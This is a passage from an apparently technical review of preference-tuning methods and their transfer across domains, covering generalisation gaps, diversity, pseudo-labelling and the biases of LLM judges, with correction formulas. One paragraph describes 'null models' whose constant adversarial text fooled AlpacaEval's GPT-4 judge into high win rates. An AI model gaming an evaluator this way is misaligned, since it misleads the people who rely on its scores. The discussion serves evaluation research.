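| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 94% |
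| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 97% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 121% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | undefined in practice |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 243% |
| DPO without SFT | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | 56% |
| KTO without SFT | 79.00 | 41.00 | 38.00 | 74% |
| ORPO without SFT | 64.22 | 47.60 | 16.62 | 164% |

The two DPO runs are easy to confuse, but their scores on news differ by about 20 points. One run had SFT on Reddit before DPO, and its scores, 89.87 and 58.09, are the ones Karouzos and colleagues discuss most. They call this run source-only and again list it with a Reddit SFT stage in a later control experiment. The other run went straight from the pretrained model to DPO and reached only 38.29 on news.

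They conclude from these results that offline methods over-specialise to the source domain. DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's. They plausibly suggest that this is because an offline method trains on one fixed set of Reddit responses, so every step strengthens whatever distinguishes the winners in that set. An online method instead trains on fresh responses that change as the model changes.

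The news scores give little support to this reading. DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within 1.6 points of one another on news. With 500 test articles, for example, the standard error of the difference between two such win rates would be about 3 points, so this is a tie. The three gaps differ because the Reddit scores differ, with DPO leading GRPO by 27 points and PPO by 46. A developer choosing among these three models for news would have no reason to avoid DPO, and would have a strong reason to choose it if they also had Reddit posts to summarise.

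DPO's gap is also less than 3 points wider than the untuned model's. DPO retained 94% of its Reddit gain on news, or 83% when measured in log odds.

The retained gain is unreliable for the online methods. GRPO's 243% comes from dividing a large gain on news by a modest one on Reddit. PPO ended 0.67 points below the untuned model on Reddit, and dividing by that number gives a meaningless figure of about −6,500%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's negative gap partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

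Excluding SFT's contribution, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, a retained gain of 73% (50% in log odds), while GRPO gained 3 on Reddit and 23 on news. DPO did specialise in the sense that what it learned helped more on Reddit than on news, but this did not reduce its performance on news.

KTO and ORPO scored lower on news than the online methods, but over-specialisation is a poor explanation. When applied after SFT, ORPO changed both win rates by less than 2 points, so the model had learned almost nothing from it that could fail to transfer. ORPO was designed to replace SFT, and the run that used it that way had a smaller gap than the untuned model. KTO's gap was within a point of the untuned model's.

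The strongest support for the paper's interpretation comes from DPO and KTO without SFT. Compared with plain SFT, DPO alone scored 26 points higher on Reddit but only 2 points higher on news, and KTO alone scored 19 points higher on Reddit and 5 points higher on news. There is no matching run of PPO or GRPO without SFT, so these results can't show that an online method would have transferred better from the same starting point.

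The proposed mechanism also has a weak point. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on the same fixed Reddit pairs. If those pairs contain cues that matter only on Reddit, the reward model can learn them and pass them on to the tuned model. Nobody has explained why GRPO would gain so much on news and so little on Reddit if it was following a model of Reddit preferences.

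The methods' different learning rates are a further confound. Karouzos and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO, $10^{-6}$ for PPO and GRPO, and $8\times10^{-7}$ for KTO. These rates can't fully explain the differences between methods, because the same rate has different effects in different algorithms and KTO reached 81% on Reddit with the lowest rate. Still, a model that has moved further from its starting point has had more opportunity to specialise. It would be fairer to stop every method at the same Reddit score, or at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and then compare the news scores.

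The order of the methods also differs from 2023, when DPO beat PPO on news. Here PPO is slightly ahead on news and far behind on Reddit. Both studies report one score per configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs, so their two disagreeing results don't establish an order.

### Olmo gives a different answer

On Olmo the source-only recipe produced the opposite pattern. The gap was −0.96 for DPO and 1.24 for KTO, but 6.51 for PPO and 8.30 for GRPO. DPO and KTO had small gaps because they had learned almost nothing, so these figures don't show that the online methods over-specialise more. The following table compares the win rates of DPO and KTO with those of models whose SFT stage included news summaries as well as Reddit ones. The preference stage used the same Reddit judgments for all of them.

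| Olmo | Reddit, after SFT on Reddit | News, after SFT on Reddit | Reddit, after mixed SFT | News, after mixed SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.09 | 39.04 | 41.50 | 40.40 |
| DPO | 40.74 | 41.70 | 87.78 | 66.90 |
| KTO | 40.88 | 39.64 | 77.35 | 62.06 |
| ORPO | 67.27 | 54.00 | 65.07 | 56.60 |
| PPO | 48.21 | 41.70 | 46.28 | 42.92 |
| GRPO | 51.10 | 42.80 | 72.45 | 55.87 |

Among the source-only runs, ORPO, an offline method, did best on news and kept 58% of its Reddit gain there. PPO and GRPO, which are online methods, kept about 40%. Gains are measured from the untuned scores of 41.78 and 39.14.

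DPO's results in the table are hard to explain as transfer. Adding news to the SFT stage raised DPO's final win rate on Reddit by 47 points, although the two SFT models had nearly equal win rates before DPO. News articles can't plausibly teach a model that much about Reddit posts. It seems more likely that DPO failed to train properly when it started from the SFT model without news.

Karouzos and colleagues cite the successful run's gap of 20.88 as a case of DPO amplifying source specialisation. Yet the same run scored 66.90 on news, the highest Olmo reached without a teacher model. The failed run had a smaller gap, so it would be considered more robust if the gap were the only measure.

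### From engineering questions to cooking questions

In the second test, both datasets come from Reddit. The source is AskEngineers, a forum for engineering questions, and the target is AskCulinary, a forum for cooking. Both datasets contain questions with pairs of answers and a human preference within each pair.

The gaps were small for question answering. For Llama with the source-only recipe, they ranged from −7.11 points (GRPO) to 2.08 (KTO), compared with −6.78 before tuning. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the change of domain has little effect on question answering, probably because general signs of helpfulness transfer more readily than the style of news summaries.

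| Llama, tuned on AskEngineers | Engineering | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.59 | 61.37 |
| SFT | 60.74 | 60.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.73 | 61.45 |
| SFT, then KTO | 61.03 | 58.95 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 54.14 | 58.34 |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.10 | 58.05 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.89 | 62.00 |

In absolute scores, none of these models beat the untuned Llama on cooking by as much as a point, and four did worse. DPO gained 6.14 points on engineering and 0.08 on cooking, a retained gain of 1%. Its gap is close to zero because tuning raised the engineering score to the level the cooking score already had. There is therefore no sign that learned helpfulness carried over to cooking, although the gains on engineering were so small that there was little to carry over.

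SFT on engineering answers raised Olmo's cooking score from 57.34 to 64.35. Every preference-tuning method then lowered it, four of them to between 57.53 and 58.55 and ORPO to 48.08. Preference tuning on engineering judgments seems to have undone the benefit of SFT.

The judge may also have missed part of the difference between the forums. Source-only models scored 3 to 4 points lower on cooking when a second judge had to consider whether an answer suited a cook.

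A win rate for general helpfulness can also hide differences between methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) scored PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO separately on five qualities, using familiar and unfamiliar datasets. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO best balanced brevity with useful extra information. A method's rank may depend on which quality the judge rewards.

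### Supervised fine-tuning on the target

A developer often has examples from the target domain, such as the news sites' highlights, but no judgments about them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore tried SFT on news summaries, alone or mixed with Reddit summaries, before preference tuning on the Reddit judgments.

For Llama, mixed SFT alone raised the news score to 57.31, about the same as the best result from source-only preference tuning. DPO on Reddit judgments then raised the news score to 68.50 and the Reddit score to 87.72. The news gain is fairly good evidence of transfer, since the judgments were about Reddit posts and the model had already learned from news examples what a news summary looks like. KTO and ORPO did not improve the same SFT model on either domain. GRPO added about 3 points on news, and PPO added less than 1.

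SFT on news alone was a less useful starting point, and offline preference tuning apparently had almost no effect on the resulting models. After SFT, Llama scored 66.20 on Reddit and 54.90 on news, and DPO raised these scores only to 67.83 and 56.82. The diversity scores were identical to two decimals before and after DPO, KTO or ORPO.

The order of the SFT stages made a large difference as well. Llama scored 56.40 on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.22 after the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that learning the target's style early gives later training a stable foundation, whereas late training on the target damages skills learned on the source. But a simpler pattern fits the numbers:

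| SFT stages (Llama) | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Reddit, then news | 61.00 | 35.22 |
| News only | 66.20 | 54.90 |
| News, then Reddit | 67.23 | 56.40 |

In both orders, the second stage changed the win rates by no more than 1.5 points. Training on news second barely changed the quality of the model's summaries, which is strange because the same stage raised the win rate on news by 39 points when it came first.

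Starting from the model with SFT on news and then Reddit, DPO reached 91.88 on Reddit and 65.56 on news. Without the Reddit SFT stage, DPO had barely changed the scores. The pattern was reversed on Olmo, where DPO reached 91.00 on Reddit after SFT on news alone but had little effect after SFT on Reddit. Whether DPO worked at all therefore depended largely on the SFT stage. Many of the differences between adaptation strategies may reflect this rather than how well a learned preference transfers.

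### Pseudo-labelling

The highest news scores came from pseudo-labelling, which makes preference pairs for the target domain without human raters. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three summaries of each news article. They paired each one with the existing human-written summary, labelling the teacher's summary as preferred and the human's as rejected. No one compared the two summaries in each pair, but in a check on 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's 96.5% of the time. They then trained the student model on this material with both SFT and preference tuning.

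SFT on the teacher's answers alone raised Llama's news score to 83.37. Adding KTO or ORPO kept the score within a point of that, while DPO lowered it to 78.50, GRPO to 80.19 and PPO to 61.42. The whole gain therefore came from SFT, and the preference stage at best preserved it. On cooking questions, the same SFT brought Llama to 76.04, well above the 64.94 it reached with SFT on human answers. Olmo scored about the same whether it was trained on the teacher's answers (66.74) or the human ones (66.68).

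These scores don't measure transfer, because the model trains on the target domain. The test also closely resembles the training, since the training pairs rank the teacher's writing above human reference summaries and the win rate is how often the judge ranks the model's writing above such summaries.

A control experiment tested whether the benefit came from the teacher's quality or from the relevance of news data. It trained Llama on the same teacher's summaries of Reddit posts instead.

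| Training data (Llama) | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, human Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| SFT, teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 |
| SFT, teacher's news summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| DPO, human Reddit data | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| DPO, teacher's Reddit data | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| DPO, teacher's news data | 95.79 | 78.50 |

Training on the teacher's Reddit summaries raised the news score by 8 points for SFT and 5 for DPO. Switching to the teacher's news data added another 39 points for SFT and 16 for DPO. Since the teacher was the same, Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to domain relevance.

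But the news data also produced better summaries of Reddit posts. Models tuned without any Reddit posts scored 95.70 and 95.79 on Reddit, above the models trained on the teacher's Reddit summaries. If relevance explained the gain, the gain should be mainly on news. In log odds, switching to news data helped slightly more on Reddit than on news, both for SFT (2.1 against 1.8) and for DPO (0.87 against 0.77). The gain in percentage points is larger on news, but the Reddit scores are close to the ceiling and have less room to rise.

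The control therefore rules out the teacher's general quality as the main cause, but it does not show that domain relevance is the cause. The news data also differ from the Reddit data in other ways, such as length. The articles average 760 tokens and the Reddit posts 310, and training on longer texts may improve a model's summaries of any kind of text. A third set of teacher summaries, of long texts that are neither news nor Reddit posts, would help separate these explanations.

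A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well on news, so quantity does not explain the result, even though the full news set has 287,000 articles, three times the number of Reddit pairs. With the smaller set, the news score rose from 83.37 to 83.68 for SFT, from 83.01 to 84.38 for KTO and from 82.38 to 82.58 for ORPO, while it fell from 78.50 to 77.08 for DPO. The Reddit scores of SFT and ORPO dropped by 3 to 5 points. For developers, the small amount of data needed is perhaps the most useful result in the study, because generating less data lowers the cost of the method.

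Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the choice of preference-tuning method. ORPO's news score on Llama fits that conclusion, ranging from 35 to 82 depending on the strategy, but PPO's stayed between 58 and 61 under every strategy.

### What pseudo-labelling does to variety

The drawback of pseudo-labelling is that the model writes nearly the same summary of an article every time. Karouzos and colleagues ran Kirk and colleagues' diversity test on news articles. The table gives Llama's semantic diversity score, which is 0 when all 16 summaries of an article mean the same thing.

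| Llama | Diversity, source-only | News win rate, source-only | Diversity, pseudo-labelled | News win rate, pseudo-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 36.07 | 0.07 | 83.37 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 58.09 | 0.07 | 78.50 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 51.10 | 0.07 | 83.01 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 35.30 | 0.08 | 82.38 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 59.69 | 0.22 | 61.42 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 58.78 | 0.25 | 80.19 |

The collapse happens during SFT, before any preference tuning. The score for distinct words and phrases also falls, from 0.86 after SFT on Reddit to 0.51 after SFT on the teacher's summaries. The student copies the teacher's phrasing, including a stock template for describing articles. By contrast, the loss that Kirk and colleagues found arose during reinforcement learning.

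PPO and GRPO start from the collapsed SFT model and recover some variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own responses, and describe online methods as preserving diversity. With source-only training, however, PPO has the lowest semantic score in the column, below DPO. The description fits GRPO better. GRPO matches DPO's source-only news score with clearly more variety, and after pseudo-labelling its win rate is 3 points lower than SFT's but its diversity score is more than three times as high. Any case for GRPO over DPO in these experiments rests more on diversity than on the generalisation gap.

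Pseudo-labelling also produces summaries that imply one another more often and contradict one another less. The paper calls this desirable for news and recommends pseudo-labelling where reliability matters most, and mixed SFT and online methods for creative work. Consistent summaries aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake in all 16.

These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters working in English, and larger models may forget less or specialise differently. The researchers checked GPT-5-nano against human raters only on the forum questions, so its judgments of the summaries, which determine the summarisation win rates, remain unchecked. Each test also ran in only one direction. Because the researchers did not tune models on news judgments and then test them on Reddit posts, they cannot separate the difficulty of moving away from Reddit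 from the peculiarities of news, such as its weak references.

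## Model judges: what a win rate shows on unfamiliar prompts

A model judge that is less accurate on news articles than on Reddit posts can make a tuned model seem to transfer badly when it transfers well. A judge that scores polished writing higher can hide a real failure to transfer, because style carries over easily from one subject to another.

### How a judged comparison works

Researchers insert the prompt, the tuned model's response and the reference into a fixed template and ask the judge to choose between the two answers. Karouzos and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano which of two summaries better covered an article's most important points without irrelevant details, and told it to rank them as most people would. For forum questions, they asked it which response was more helpful and told it to answer only A or B.

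Model judges often favour the response in a particular position. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, observed that GPT-4 tended to pick the first response. Researchers therefore randomise the order so that neither model benefits on average, but the errors remain and pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose a model deserves to win 70% of comparisons, and the judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 40% of them and judges the rest correctly. The model wins half of that 40%, so its reported win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. Asking the same judge again may not expose the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, reports that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe position bias.

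The rule for ties also affects the win rate. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30, its score is 55% when a tie counts as half a win, 57% when the researchers drop ties, and 70% when a tie counts as a win. Janiak and colleagues used the last rule, so a score of 50% in their study doesn't mean the model matched the reference. A forced choice between A and B allows no ties, so even a slight bias in the judge decides every close case.

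### Agreement with people

The first argument for model judges is that they are cheaper and faster than human raters. Collecting enough votes on a new model can take weeks or months on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Karouzos and colleagues report more than 200 win rates for summaries and forum answers. Having people judge 500 prompts for each win rate would take over 100,000 comparisons, more than OpenAI's paid raters made for the whole Reddit dataset.

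Model judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters had already compared. It chose the same summary as the raters for 71.7% of the Reddit pairs and 65.5% of the news pairs, while the raters had agreed with one another on about 70% and 66%, respectively.

Karouzos and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's judgements on the forum questions against those of volunteers. For each forum, three volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking.

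This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of whether the judge works equally well on both forums. With 60 pairs per forum, the difference between the two agreement rates has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a 10-point drop. The researchers also left out pairs that volunteers called a tie, although the judge had to choose a winner for such pairs when it scored the models. The volunteers did not need to know about engineering or cooking, so they may have missed the same mistakes as the judge.

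Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. One volunteer agreed with the judge on 80% of the cooking pairs, but kappa was only 0.30, which implies about 71% agreement by chance alone. Across all volunteers, kappa with the judge ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. Volunteers agreed no better with each other, with an average kappa of 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. People disagree a lot about which forum answer is more helpful, so a judge that agrees with them as well as they agree with each other has met a low standard.

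Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with three expert annotators and found 98.4% agreement on safety, 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness. A judge could therefore be less accurate on a target where brevity matters more, even if it got no worse at assessing any single quality. The annotators rated answers from four ready-made models, so the agreement rates may not hold for the smaller models the researchers tuned.

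### Cooks, engineers and a stock template

Karouzos and colleagues noticed that models tuned on engineering answers wrote about cooking like engineers. When asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model with SFT and DPO on engineering data wrote mostly about sticking, burning, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. A model also given SFT on cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. The ordinary judge counted both kinds of answer as helpful.

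To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a second instruction, which cast the judge as a culinary critic. It had to consider both helpfulness and whether the answer sounded like a professional cook, with common kitchen terms and no engineering jargon. These are Llama's win rates on the cooking questions:

| Training | Ordinary judge | Domain-aware judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 |
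| SFT on engineering, DPO on engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 |
| SFT on cooking, DPO on engineering | 64.69 | 61.92 |
| SFT on both, DPO on engineering | 58.80 | 60.94 |
| SFT on the teacher's cooking answers | 76.04 | 77.60 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's cooking answers | 75.52 | 79.00 |

Changing the instruction lowered source-only DPO's score by almost 4 points and raised pseudo-labelled DPO's by 3.5, so the pseudo-labelled model's lead grew from 14 points to 21. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the near-zero generalisation gaps on forum questions partly reflect an insensitive judge. They also take pseudo-labelled DPO's higher score as confirmation that the model had really adapted to cooking.

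The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the third row of the table. A model trained on cooks' answers, with no engineering data, lost 3.5 points, about as much as the models trained on engineers' answers. The domain-aware judge must therefore be penalising something other than engineering habits. Perhaps it favours a polished, professional tone, which the teacher model's answers have and Reddit users' answers mostly lack. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against those of real cooks.

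Using the second judge's score changes the generalisation gap for source-only DPO from −0.7 to 3.1 points, but this is not a corrected gap, because the engineering score still comes from the ordinary judge. A fair comparison would need an equally demanding judge for engineering.

In the summaries, the judge missed a different problem. Models trained on the teacher's news summaries often used a template that stated what the article discusses, then what the author argues or describes, and finally what the article also recommends. Using exact matching, Karouzos and colleagues found this template in about 10% of these pseudo-labelled models' summaries, compared with about 0.2% of both the human references and the source-trained models' summaries. The teacher's rate was 10.5%.

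A judge that reads one article and two summaries at a time can't detect this repetition, even if the judge is accurate or human. Each templated summary may be good by itself. The 83% win rate for pseudo-labelled SFT therefore doesn't rule out that a person would find the model tiresome after reading twenty of its summaries. Detecting the repetition requires a measure computed over many outputs, such as the diversity scores that Karouzos and colleagues also report.

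### Length, style and constant answers

Length is the most studied bias, and much of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much the win rate depends on response length. They had the baseline model compete against itself and changed only a sentence in its prompt. Its win rate was 50.0% with the standard prompt, 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

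Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict for model $m$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a_m + b_m \tanh\!\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})} + c_m d_x\right).$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, $b_m$ is the effect of length on the verdicts it receives, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function makes the effect level off when the difference in length is large. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the difference in length to zero and average the predictions to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. With this correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

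*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model writes some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter. This limits the correction in transfer tests, because a model that learned brevity on Reddit may write short summaries of every news article, and the corrected score then relies on extrapolation. The correction also sets the length difference to zero, which removes a real advantage on the target if readers want longer summaries of long articles and the model supplies them.

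Length bias can also distort comparisons between tuning methods. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, DPO models tended to write longer answers than PPO models, so a judge biased towards longer answers would favour DPO for a reason unrelated to transfer.

Tone seems to matter even more than length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a successful tuned model's answers to the 500 questions in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. When judges also rated separate qualities, the style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness. The correlations are weaker evidence than the altered answers, because a better model may be better in every respect.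 Some human readers would also miss a single wrong fact in a long answer.

In the same study, Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This could reflect excellent transfer from technical subjects to history, or a judge that mainly scores presentation, since a model's style is much the same on every subject. If the judge mainly scores presentation, a small generalisation gap shows that the style transferred but gives little evidence about the content.

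People share some of the model judges' preferences, so replacing the judge with ordinary users would remove only part of the problem. Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a model judge, correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two benchmarks that have known correct answers. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, correlated with the same benchmarks at 0.68 and 0.65, which is higher but still far from perfect.

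In the most extreme demonstration, Zheng and colleagues built "null models" that give the same text in reply to every instruction. With a text designed to confuse GPT-4, the judge, about what it was comparing, a null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. Length control raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% because its text was short. The researchers developed the text on other public instructions, without access to AlpacaEval's.

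This was a deliberate attack, and an ordinary tuned model is very unlikely to produce such text by accident. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so GPT-4 could detect plain irrelevance. The result is mainly a warning about leaderboards, where developers gain from a high score, but it also shows that a high win rate alone cannot prove that a model answered the questions.

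### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also favour models trained on answers from related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had all three larger models judge the students against one another.

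The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 20%. The score averages this excess over both judges and their students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9% respectively, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The bias was largest for the smallest students and grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set.

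Pseudo-labelling can lead to this bias because a small student learns entirely from a teacher's text. Karouzos and colleagues used a Llama teacher and an OpenAI judge. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage with that pairing, though their judge was an older OpenAI model.

However, the near-zero score shows only that the two judges didn't differ in their favouritism. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may overrate both students by the same amount, and the score would still be zero. GPT-5-nano preferred the Llama teacher's answers to the human references on 97.5% of a sample of cooking questions, although the references were answers that forum users had preferred. The teacher's answers may be that much better. But the same judge then scored the students, so any bias towards the teacher's style would affect both the validation of the training data and the final win rates.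 Human ratings of a few hundred of these pairs would show whether the judge has such a bias.

### How judge error creates a false gap

Even a judge with no favourites can produce a misleading generalisation gap if it makes more mistakes on the target. Suppose that people would prefer a tuned model's response to the reference in 70% of comparisons on both source and target, so that transfer is perfect. The judge picks the response that people would pick 80% of the time on the source and 65% of the time on the target, and its errors are equally likely in either direction. It reports a win when it correctly recognises one or when it mistakes a loss for one:

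$$\text{source: } 0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.62, \qquad \text{target: } 0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.56.$$

The result is a false gap of 6 points. These errors move every win rate towards 50%, and the shift is larger on the target. The false gap is therefore 12 points for a model that truly wins 90% of comparisons and zero for one that wins half. A model that truly wins 30% even seems to do 6 points better on the target. When researchers compare tuning methods by their gaps, a judge like this penalises the method with the highest true win rate.

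The judge's errors also lower the measured retained gain. If the untuned model's true win rate was 50% on both sets, tuning added 20 points on each, and the true retained gain is 100%. The gains measured with the judge would be 12 and 6 points, which gives a retained gain of 50%.

Real errors are rarely so symmetrical. A judge with 80% accuracy and balanced errors could never report a win rate above 80%, yet several of Karouzos and colleagues' models have win rates above 90%. On those pairs the judge must be more accurate than that, or its errors must favour the tuned model. Kirk and colleagues' check of GPT-4 against human labellers shows how lopsided errors can be. It used 25 prompts for each dataset, with two labellers for every pair:

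| Win rate against the reference | Reddit, GPT-4 | Reddit, people | News, GPT-4 | News, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 40% | 8% | 30% |
| PPO | 40% | 48% | 24% | 30% |

On this sample, GPT-4's choices give SFT a gap of 32 points and PPO a gap of 16, which would make PPO the more robust method. The labellers' choices give gaps of 10 and 18, which would make SFT more robust. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on 72% of the SFT model's news summaries, but nearly all of the disagreements went the same way. The percentages imply that GPT-4 called a loss where the labellers called a win in about 25% of the verdicts, and the reverse in only 3%.

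These figures are rough because with 25 articles, 8% is two wins. In the full test, the gaps measured with GPT-4 were similar for both methods. The example still shows that a judge can have an acceptable agreement rate and produce a badly wrong win rate.

Judges' accuracy often seems to change from one domain to another. In *Reliability without Validity*, some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking of 21 when the benchmark changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges of harmful responses with human labels and finds that accuracy varies with the category of harm, the model under test and the type of attack. A test of whether refusals transfer from one category of harm to another may therefore change the judge's accuracy along with the prompts. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a judge that is reliable on free-form answers is not necessarily reliable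 on the behaviour of agents, and changes in formatting reduce judges' performance more than changes in meaning.

### Correcting for judge error

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect. Write $w$ for the true win rate and $p$ for the reported one. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true wins that it reports as wins, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of true losses that it reports as losses. Then

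$$p = q_1 w + (1-q_0)(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In the example above, it gives 70% on both the source, (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60, and the target, (0.56 − 0.35)/0.30.

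Researchers must estimate the judge's error rates by checking its verdicts against human ratings of the same comparisons. This calibration set must contain enough true wins to estimate the sensitivity and enough true losses to estimate the specificity. For a transfer test, it must also come from the target. Applying the source error rates to the target in the example would give (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60, or 60%, which would widen the false gap from 6 points to 10.

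Lee and colleagues show that their method stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets have different true win rates. But they assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, which may not hold when the domain changes.

A test of the correction method used Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to detect most differences between tuning methods.

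The width comes from dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J, which magnifies errors in the estimates when it is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the worked example, it is 0.6 on the source and 0.3 on the target. With 200 randomly chosen calibration pairs from each domain and unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected win rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points on the source and 22 on the target. Counting the people's choices on the same 200 pairs, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 6 points.

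Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with balanced errors must be more than about 85% accurate for this correction to beat a plain count of the same human labels. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

Calibrating a judge on one model and applying the result to another is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with a shared calibration set widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J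 of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting any corrected comparison. A transfer study could likewise report J for source and target.

Fiedler's preferred alternative, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat w = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}}).$$

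The first term is the win rate on the calibration pairs according to human labels. The bracket is the win rate the judge gives on the full test set minus the one it gives on the calibration pairs, and the method chooses the weight $\lambda$ to minimise random error. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the win rate from the human labels alone. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points. PPI++ also needs a separate calibration set for every model.

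Having people judge the summaries would still be affordable for the most disputed results. They could compare 200 summaries with the references for each combination of model and domain, which makes 800 in all for the Llama models tuned with DPO and GRPO on Reddit data. Even without a model judge, this would measure the difference between the two models' generalisation gaps with a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with the 28-point difference estimated from GPT-5-nano's verdicts.

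## Explicit and implicit reward models: accuracy on unfamiliar data

A reward's accuracy is the share of already judged response pairs that it ranks correctly. This measure is easier to obtain than a tuned model's win rate, and it works equally well for an explicit reward model and for the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model.

### Three models and six sets of judgments

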